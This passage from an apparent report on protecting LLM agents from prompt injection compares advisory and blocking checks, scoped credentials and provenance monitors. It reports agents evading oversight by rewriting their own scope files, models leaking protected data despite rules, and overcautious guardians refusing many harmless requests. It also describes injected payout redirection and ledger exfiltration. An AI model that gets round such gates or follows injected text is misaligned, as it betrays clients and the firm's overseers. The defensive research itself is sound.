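Users push back more on larger questions. When Claude presents a plan for approval, they reject it 39% of the time. Many of them presumably disagree only about how to do the work, so the figure is weak evidence that people would spot a dangerous plan.

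### The same checks as advice and as blocks

The studies of doubt and approval measure whether a warning changes a decision. The bug-fixing experiment in *EviACT* measures the effect on the final result, but that result was repair quality, not security.

The comparison is more informative when it includes a version of the agent without these checks. All figures are averages over three runs on the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks.

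| Use of the checks | Tasks solved | Gain over no checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | |
| Advice | 72.7% | 4.4 points |
| Blocking | 81.0% | 12.7 points |

Advice therefore improved results about a third as much as blocking did. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is 5.7 to 11.1 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Blocking also cost less, at about 1 cent per task compared with 3.4 cents for advice, which suggests that the advised agent spent longer on attempts that could not succeed.

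Part of the gap comes from redirecting the agent rather than refusing bad steps. When a patch keeps failing its tests, the blocking version sends the agent back to look for the bug elsewhere. It did this in about 15% of tasks and then solved 24% of those, which added about 3.6 percentage points. A security monitor that only blocks steps would lack this benefit, but one that directed the bookkeeping agent to resend its query without the ledger might keep some of it.

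Even a blocking check guarantees only what it tests. The researchers examined 100 patches that had passed every check, for bugs from four collections. They found that 12 passed the tests without properly fixing the bug, and they could not determine whether another 10 were correct.

### The case for advice

Blocking also prevents some useful work. Eleven of the bug-fixing tasks were solved only with advice, although some may be due to chance. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues argue in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) that advice is often the better choice for chat systems.

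Guardian models check users' requests before the main model answers. A blocking guardian replaces the answer with a fixed refusal. If its developers had a stricter idea of risk than the company that deploys it, it refuses requests that the company wants its model to answer. Huang and colleagues' guardian, GuardAdvisor, instead produces a label and a short explanation. The software puts the explanation in front of any request that raises a concern, and the main model answers under its own rules.

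Their tests confirm that unnecessary refusals can be a serious problem, though its size depends on the guardian.

| Guardian | Harmless requests judged correctly | Harmful requests judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.1% | 96.1% |
| Granite Guardian | 92.1% | 89.1% |
| GuardAdvisor | 95.1% | 86.0% |

If used to block requests, Llama Guard 3 would refuse about 43% of the harmless requests in this test, while Granite Guardian would refuse about 8%. A company troubled by Llama Guard 3's refusals could therefore avoid many of them by switching to Granite Guardian, without giving up blocking.

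GuardAdvisor's explanations also improved some answers. An LLM judge compared GPT-4o mini's answers with and without them. On harmless requests with typos and similar noise, it rated the advised answer better in 63.1% of cases and the original better in 34.3%. On requests that tested whether the model was honest about its own limits, the figures were 68.8% and 28.0%. Poor advice makes answers worse, however. When GPT-4o wrote the explanations for the noisy requests, the judge rated the original answer better in 59.1% of cases and the advised answer better in 39.5%.

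The extra time was 2% to 3% when one request in a thousand was harmful and 8% to 10% when one in ten was. It rose because the main model has to process flagged requests again.

None of this measures how often the main model complies with a harmful request despite the warning (a in the formula). The win rates are for harmless requests. The claim that advice reduces refusals rests on two worked examples, a request for romantic fiction and a question about reproductive health. Huang and colleagues tested chat answers rather than agents whose calls send emails or change records.

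Their argument still applies to the bookkeeping firm's false alarms. With the invented numbers, blocking stops 54 more harmful calls than warning does, but it also refuses about 10,000 legitimate ones. If staff could recognise every false alert, warnings would stop no legitimate calls, and blocking would lose about 185 of them for each extra harmful call it stopped. If staff heeded false alerts as often as true ones, warnings would also stop about 4,000 legitimate calls, and blocking would lose about 111 more than warning for each extra harmful call it stopped.

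Whether those wrong refusals are acceptable depends on the action. A wrongly refused payment lookup may delay the bookkeeper by a minute, so 111 of them would add up to less than two hours. Sending Alder's ledger to a supplier could lose the firm its client.

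## What turns these defences into hard gates, and what does that cost?

Refusing some legitimate calls is easiest to justify for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending out a client's ledger. To block harmful actions of this kind reliably, the firm has to move the decision outside the model. For reads, it can build the tools so that the model cannot request another client's data. Actions are harder to restrict because the agent has to propose a recipient or an amount, so software must check each proposed value before the tool runs.

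### Five invariants for reading

Baig and colleagues designed their hotel system around five invariants, conditions that should hold whatever the agent does. Applied to the bookkeeping firm, they are:

1. No tool has an argument that selects a client, so the agent can request September's invoices but cannot ask for Birch's.
2. The server takes the permitted clients only from a login token whose signature it has verified.
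3. Software below the tools adds the client condition to every query, so a developer who writes a new tool cannot leave it out.
4. The same condition applies to every joined table that holds client data.
5. Every result passes through one function that masks personal details the work does not require.

Removing the argument does little without the signed token. In the 373-trial experiment, some agents that could no longer name another hotel still reached its data by changing the stored scope.

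The rule about arguments also has an exception for users who may work on several hotels. A separate tool lists the hotels, and the server checks the chosen one against the user's entitlement. If the agent chooses, the original weakness returns, because the small print in an invoice could lead it to choose Birch. To prevent this, the bookkeeper would have to select Alder herself before the agent starts.

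Python's usual pattern for a digit also matches Arabic-Indic and Devanagari digits, so two group names in the token that look different to an administrator could grant access to the same hotel. The server now accepts only the digits 0 to 9. It also refuses the whole login if one grant is malformed, because ignoring the bad grant would silently remove some of the user's access and look like an ordinary fault. This rule once locked a real account out of its hotels after an administrator clicked in the wrong place, and the server now skips and records that particular mistake.

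The masking function hides telephone numbers and email addresses and reduces dates of birth to the year. It leaves guests' names visible because reception staff need to know who is arriving. No setting turns it off, because Baig and colleagues expect that someone would eventually find it switched off during an incident. In a random sample of 500 records, the function masked every telephone number. But it recognises personal data by column name, so it would miss a number someone typed into a comments field.

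### Enforcement in the database or in the application

If the firm had 30 tools and 20 tables, a developer could forget the client condition in up to 600 places. Baig and colleagues describe two ways to add it in one place.

The database engine can enforce the retrieval scope. The agent's database account is then allowed to read only from views, which are stored queries that already contain the scope condition. If a tool tries to query an underlying table directly, the database returns an error. PostgreSQL and SQL Server can get the same result with row-level security, but MySQL, which the hotels use, lacks it, so the operator has to build the views. MySQL also can't make the stored scope read-only, so any code that gains control of the connection could change it.

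Alternatively, all tools can send their queries through a single application module. The module accepts only query objects from its own builder, which always adds the condition, and raises an error if a tool passes ordinary query text. But the module's database account can still read everything.

| | Database engine | Application module |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the database | A view or policy for each table | None |
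| A tool's author forgets the condition | The view already contains it | The program stops with an error |
| Code opens its own connection with the same account | It still gets only the views | It can read every tenant's data |
| Where Baig and colleagues ran it | On a local copy of the table structure | In production |

A check is a hard gate if every path passes through it. Only the engine meets this test for everything that uses the account. The module is a gate only for tools that go through it. An analysis of the hotel system's code showed that every registered tool does, but the analysis must be repeated for each new version. Because the two arrangements differ this much, the software has no default and will not start until the operator has chosen one.

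The hotels run the weaker arrangement because installing views on the production database requires formal approval. Many companies probably have the same problem, with developers who can change the application quickly but need a review to change the database.

### What the filter costs in time

With three hotels in the user's scope, the module's query took a median of 452 milliseconds, compared with 65 for a query with only a tenant condition. Most of the difference comes from other filters rather than from tenant isolation. Hiding records marked as deleted added 346 milliseconds, and hiding records of hotels that no longer exist added about 38. No index covers both the tenant and the deletion mark, so the database has to fetch every candidate row to check whether it is deleted. Baig and colleagues expect a combined index to remove most of the delay, but they couldn't test this because they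 had only a read-only copy.

Nor does the 65-millisecond query represent the database engine. A separate comparison gives the engine's times.

| Hotels in scope | Application module | Database engine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,378 ms | 186 ms |
| 3 | 444 ms | 383 ms |
| 10 | 1,065 ms | 892 ms |
| 15 | 10,005 ms | Not measured |
| 20 | 10,117 ms | 1,549 ms |

Since nobody had installed the views on this database, the engine's times presumably come from running the query that the views would contain.

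When the scope reaches somewhere between 10 and 15 hotels, MySQL's query planner, which decides how to carry out a query, switches the module's query to a different index. Beyond that point, the query reads roughly the same large number of rows however many hotels are in scope. On a comparable system, a partner who oversees 40 clients could wait more than ten seconds for each lookup. The engine avoids this slowdown, so the safer arrangement is also faster here.

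A session restricted to one client can be slower than one restricted to several. The module took three times as long for one hotel as for three, because the query planner chose a different way to run the query. A company should therefore time queries under the scopes its users actually have.

The underlying difficulty is that a scope may be a list. Programmers often test a column against a stored list by wrapping the column in a function, which makes the database scan the whole index instead of jumping to the matching rows. A query written this way took 5,781 milliseconds for three hotels. Turning the list into a small temporary table and joining it to the data returned the same rows in 101 milliseconds, and this method also works inside a view. But it helps only where the tenant column has an index, and about a fifth of the tables the tools can use had none.

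Opening a new database connection for each request prevents one user's scope from carrying over to the next, but it added another 638 milliseconds. The connection ran through a virtual private network, so the delay would be much shorter for a server next to its database. Baig and colleagues had earlier called the delay negligible without measuring it. They now suggest reusing connections and resetting the scope each time, although a mistake in the reset would let one user's scope carry over again.

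Arceo and Narsing's filter, by comparison, added about 19 milliseconds to a search. Given this range, the delay from a hard gate on reads seems to depend more on the database's indexes than on the gate.

A filter that fails closed can also make answers wrong. In one of the hotels' larger tables, more than three quarters of the rows had no tenant recorded, so both arrangements excluded them. Excluding them is safe, but if many of Alder's invoices lacked a tenant label, the bookkeeper would get a total that was too low and would see no error.

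### A payout to an unapproved account

For actions, Mellafe Zuvic demonstrates ScopeGate with an agent that can change the bank account into which a merchant's takings go. The operator has approved one account. The agent has read text that leads it to propose the attacker's account instead, in a call with the right tool name and a correctly formed account number. ScopeGate then works through its checks in order:

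1. The policy lists the tool for changing payout accounts, so the check continues.
2. The policy gives permitted values for the account argument. The attacker's account is not among them, so ScopeGate denies the call and the tool never runs.

If the account had been on the list, a call to a tool that moves money would also need an amount between zero and a ceiling. Some actions also require an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request. A call goes ahead only if it passes every check. The published algorithm checks only that a key exists, so the payment service must still reject repeated keys.

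The version with the "NaN" bug refused a payment only if its amount was above the ceiling. The current version allows a payment only if its amount is within the range, which NaN never is. A check that refuses when its condition is false is safer for values its author did not expect.

None of the 48 prepared bypass attempts or the 29 adaptive ones succeeded, but Mellafe Zuvic was testing his own gate with simulated payments. He also chose the 48 attempts by hand, so the result cannot be used to estimate how often the gate would fail.

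An attacker facing an exact list would do better to get his account added to it. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that models' output stay off the list and that the list stay fixed during a conversation. When the haulage company really changes its bank, someone at the bookkeeping firm has to confirm the new account and enter it. This takes time, and the attacker can target that person instead of the model. In another of his tests, the injected text posed as a routine update from a finance department, and two inexpensive models tried to redirect the payout in all ten trials. ScopeGate stopped every attempt, but it could not stop the payment if an employee believed the same message and added the attacker's account to the list.

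### Limiting authority to the task

A list of Alder's contacts is the same for every task. Task-scoped authorization narrows it to what the present task needs, and the service that holds the resource checks each request against that narrower authority. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured the effect. He separates a model's decision from its consequence. For a request q, a task t and a policy p,

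C(q, t) = 1 if q is outside the authority for t, and 0 otherwise

H(q, p, t) = C(q, t) if q executes under p, and 0 otherwise

C records that the model has gone outside its task, and H records that harm followed. A gate can reduce H without changing C.

To measure this, Hagverdiyev uses a method he calls paired replay. He lets the model choose one request after it has read the injected text, saves that request, resets the simulated service and submits the same request under each of four policies. If the agent instead ran once under each policy, it might propose deleting a file in one run and reading it in another, and the results would differ even if the policies were equally good.

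The experiment tested five small, locally run models on 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. The models made 6,374 valid decisions after reading injected text, and 2,054 of these were outside the task.

| Policy | Harmful requests executed | Median time per request, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Broad token, no limit on actions or resources | 1,649 | 2.0–2.1 ms |
| Token listing permitted actions and resources | 0 | 1.9–2.0 ms |
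| The same, plus proof that the sender holds a private key | 0 | 1.3–1.8 ms |
| Separate policy engine (Open Policy Agent) | 0 | 14.4–24.4 ms |

The other 405 requests outside the task failed even with the broad token, so those failures are not evidence that the scoped policies work. All three scoped policies allowed all 2,463 permitted requests. Requiring proof of a private key added no protection here, but it is meant to make a stolen token useless, and these agents were using their own. The times cover whole requests, and a refused request ends early, so they don't show how long each check takes by itself.

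Hagverdiyev points out that a correctly enforced limit should produce this zero. Writing the limits was harder, and he did that himself for every scenario. A bookkeeping firm could do the same for routine work. Once the bookkeeper selects a client, a task called "check invoices and send summary" might always permit reading that client's invoices and payments and sending one email to the finance manager. Requests that fit no template are harder. Caldwell and colleagues found that general policies without the user's request missed nearly all violations of limits stated only in that request. If the firm asks an LLM to turn each request into a scope, the gate will enforce any mistakes the LLM makes in that scope.

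The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the agents still finished their work. After a refusal, they continued safely in 54% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, but nobody checked their final answers. A smaller test on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with planted attacks, did include that check. With injected text, attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs under a broad policy, and the agent completed 5 tasks. Under a scoped policy, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 6 tasks. The test used a single small model, which did so badly under either policy that a drop in legitimate work could easily have gone unnoticed.

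### Tracking where a value came from

Task scope can still permit a message with the wrong content. If the task allows one email to the haulage company about a disputed charge, a check on the action and the recipient will pass that email even if Alder's ledger is attached. AGATE addresses this by matching outgoing text and file paths with the sources the agent has read. Other monitors attach more information to each value.

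Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) first showed in *The Claws in Plain Sight* why a written privacy rule is insufficient. They gave five models a made-up customer profile and asked them to prepare a product offer. The prompt restricted the use of the profile, but a planted memo claimed that the offer required it. In 40 of 90 sessions, the models copied protected details such as age or income into the tool call. They still did so in 8 of 30 sessions with the most explicit version of the rule. Two of the models never mentioned making an exception in their answers, so a monitor would have had to read the tool call's arguments to catch their leaks.

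Their own monitor evaluates

allow(s, d, p, r, f)

where s is the source of a value d, p the purpose of the task, r the destination and f the field in which the value appears. The destination and permitted fields come from the tool's registration, and the purpose from the current task. Nothing the model writes can change them. The monitor could let an amount from Alder's ledger into the summary for Alder's finance manager and refuse the same amount in an email to a supplier.

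The monitor also recognises some derived values. If registered software converts an income of $175,000 into the label "premium", the monitor treats that label as income data and can keep it out of a marketing call, even if the call contains no number. A person's approval of a call covers a fingerprint of the complete call, so changing any argument cancels the approval.

The evidence is limited so far. In a replay of 12 existing sessions, the monitor blocked all 12 forbidden calls. In a second test, it blocked nine forbidden calls and allowed three authorized ones. Dong and colleagues present this as a check that the code works, and it assumes that every protected value already has correct information about its source. The monitor misses paraphrases and calculations that nobody has registered, so it would let through the remark that Alder's haulage rates look high.

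*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy language whose rules can specify which earlier call must have produced an argument. For the bookkeeper's request, the firm could require that the text of the email come from its summary tool and the recipient from Alder's entry in the client directory. The agent refers to stored results by name instead of typing out their contents, and the monitor looks up the values and the calls that produced them. An address in the small print then fails because it did not come from the directory, even if it looks like a finance manager's address.

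Agenra can also limit how often an action happens. If the firm permits one email, the monitor counts the attempt before the mail tool runs, and the attempt stays counted even if the tool fails. This prevents a duplicate when nobody knows whether the first email went out, but it also blocks a legitimate retry. The researchers verified the core of the monitor using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proofs don't cover the Python code that connects the core to the tools.

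### Gaps that remain behind a working gate

These gates do not fully solve the problem. As Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge, a monitor cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from the policy, and Agenra's own example shows how hard it is to write a complete one. In the example, an agent has to send the public parts of a report to Alice. If the policy requires only that the text be public, the agent can still send her unrelated public text. If the policy also requires that the text come from the tool that removes private fields, the agent can still run an attacker's document through that tool and send her the result. Preventing this takes a third rule, about what goes into the tool.

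Some omissions concern a series of calls rather than a single call. In an earlier pilot, Hagverdiyev saw an agent make a legitimate payment twice, and each payment was within scope. A ceiling on single payments has the same weakness, since ten payments just below it may all pass. A quota would catch both problems, but only if someone thinks to set one.

A gate on actions also doesn't check the content of a permitted message. Suppose the small print leads the agent to write that all of September's haulage charges are correct. The summary goes to the right person and contains no forbidden data, so the gate allows it and Alder overpays. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* describes harm through text alone as a limit of the whole approach. It notes that the designers of CaMeL, a well-known system that tracks where data comes from, exclude such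 harm from their goals. The bookkeeper could have a program recalculate the totals, but a person would still need to review the agent's judgement about a disputed charge.

Labels of origin can be wrong from the start, because most systems trust whatever the user enters. If the bookkeeper pastes the haulage company's message into her request, such a system treats the message's hidden instruction as hers.

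Agents can also get around the gate by changing their own scope. In the hotel experiment, five agents did this by creating a new scope file and seven by overwriting the one they had. Baig and colleagues first looked for unfamiliar file paths and found only the five. They conclude that a company should restrict what an agent can reach outside its tools, because the company controls that access, whereas how readily a model exploits an opening may change with the next update.

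### Legitimate work refused

A policy can also be too narrow. *Adaptive Evaluation* reports a test of Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that an LLM writes for the task. Testers from the security company LaunchSafe ran it on AgentDojo tasks with a small open model as the agent.

| | Without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 25.8% | 4.2% |
| Tasks completed during attacks | 45.2% | 27.1% |

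The protected agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Completion of office tasks fell from 56.3% to 28.5%, though there was no drop for banking tasks. No attack on the office tasks had succeeded even without Progent, so Progent added no measurable protection there.

Weak policies may account for part of the loss, because the same small model wrote them, whereas Progent's developers had used GPT-4o. The test covered only eight user tasks in each of three areas and hasn't been peer reviewed. CaMeL's developers report a much smaller loss, with 77% of tasks solved compared with 84% without protection, though CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens.

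Some tasks require acting on untrusted text. A payment agent has to take the amount from the supplier's invoice, so a rule against using suppliers' text in payments would stop it from working. Designers usually have the user confirm such actions. This again relies on tired approvers, who refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study.

A later policy change can block work that used to succeed, even if the change only adds permissions. Suppose the firm's list permits one email to the haulage company and, in a later entry, one to Alder's finance manager. The agent writes to the finance manager and then to the haulage company, and both emails go out. The firm then widens the haulage entry to cover either address. The monitor searches the list from the top, so the email to the finance manager now uses up the widened entry. The remaining entry covers only the finance manager, so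 the monitor refuses the email to the haulage company. The agent could also write to the finance manager twice, which the firm did not intend.

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues built a check for such changes and tested it on 51 policy revisions they wrote themselves, 30 of which broke a working sequence of calls. The check approved none of those 30 and all of the other 21. Because the revisions weren't drawn from real use, the results don't measure how often real changes break something. The check also leaves safety to a separate analysis. For example, raising a quota from one email to two keeps every existing sequence working but also permits a second email.

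### What to enforce and what to observe

In its August 2026 guide for companies, OpenAI asks for both enforcement and observation. Limits on authority must "remain effective when agents are mistaken or misaligned", and the agent's actions should leave a record that others can audit.

OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials limited to one task and one service. The service that holds the data or carries out the action should then check that the task includes the action, because a valid credential does not establish this. A sensitive action should require a new grant or a stronger approval. If a firm suspends an agent, it should stop issuing credentials to it, end its running tasks and verify that its existing credentials no longer work.

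In OpenAI's example, a coding agent reads an instruction to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test. The code repository's rules block both changes, and the agent may propose a fix but cannot merge it. Monitoring helps staff contain and investigate the attempt. OpenAI calls instructions to the agent a weak defence on their own.

The audit record should connect the person who started the work with the agent, the task, the action and its effect. A record of credentials alone is not enough. In Baig and colleagues' trials, some agents used the session file of a neighbouring trial, and the log attributed those reads to the trial that owned the file, so one Claude agent wrongly appeared to have obeyed an injected instruction. A bookkeeping firm that used such a log to investigate a leak could blame the wrong agent or bookkeeper.

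Government advice from the same summer covers both enforcement and what happens afterwards. The NCSC advises limiting credentials to the task, and ASD advises on halting agents and reversing their actions. OpenAI warns that a disclosure cannot always be undone.

OpenAI suggests deciding where a gate is necessary by identifying the most consequential result an agent can produce before another person or system must make an independent decision. If the bookkeeping firm only logs emails, that result is Alder's complete ledger in a stranger's inbox. If the firm checks each email's recipient and the origin of every attachment before sending, the worst result may be a misleading summary sent to Alder's own finance manager, which the firm can still correct if someone notices before Alder pays.
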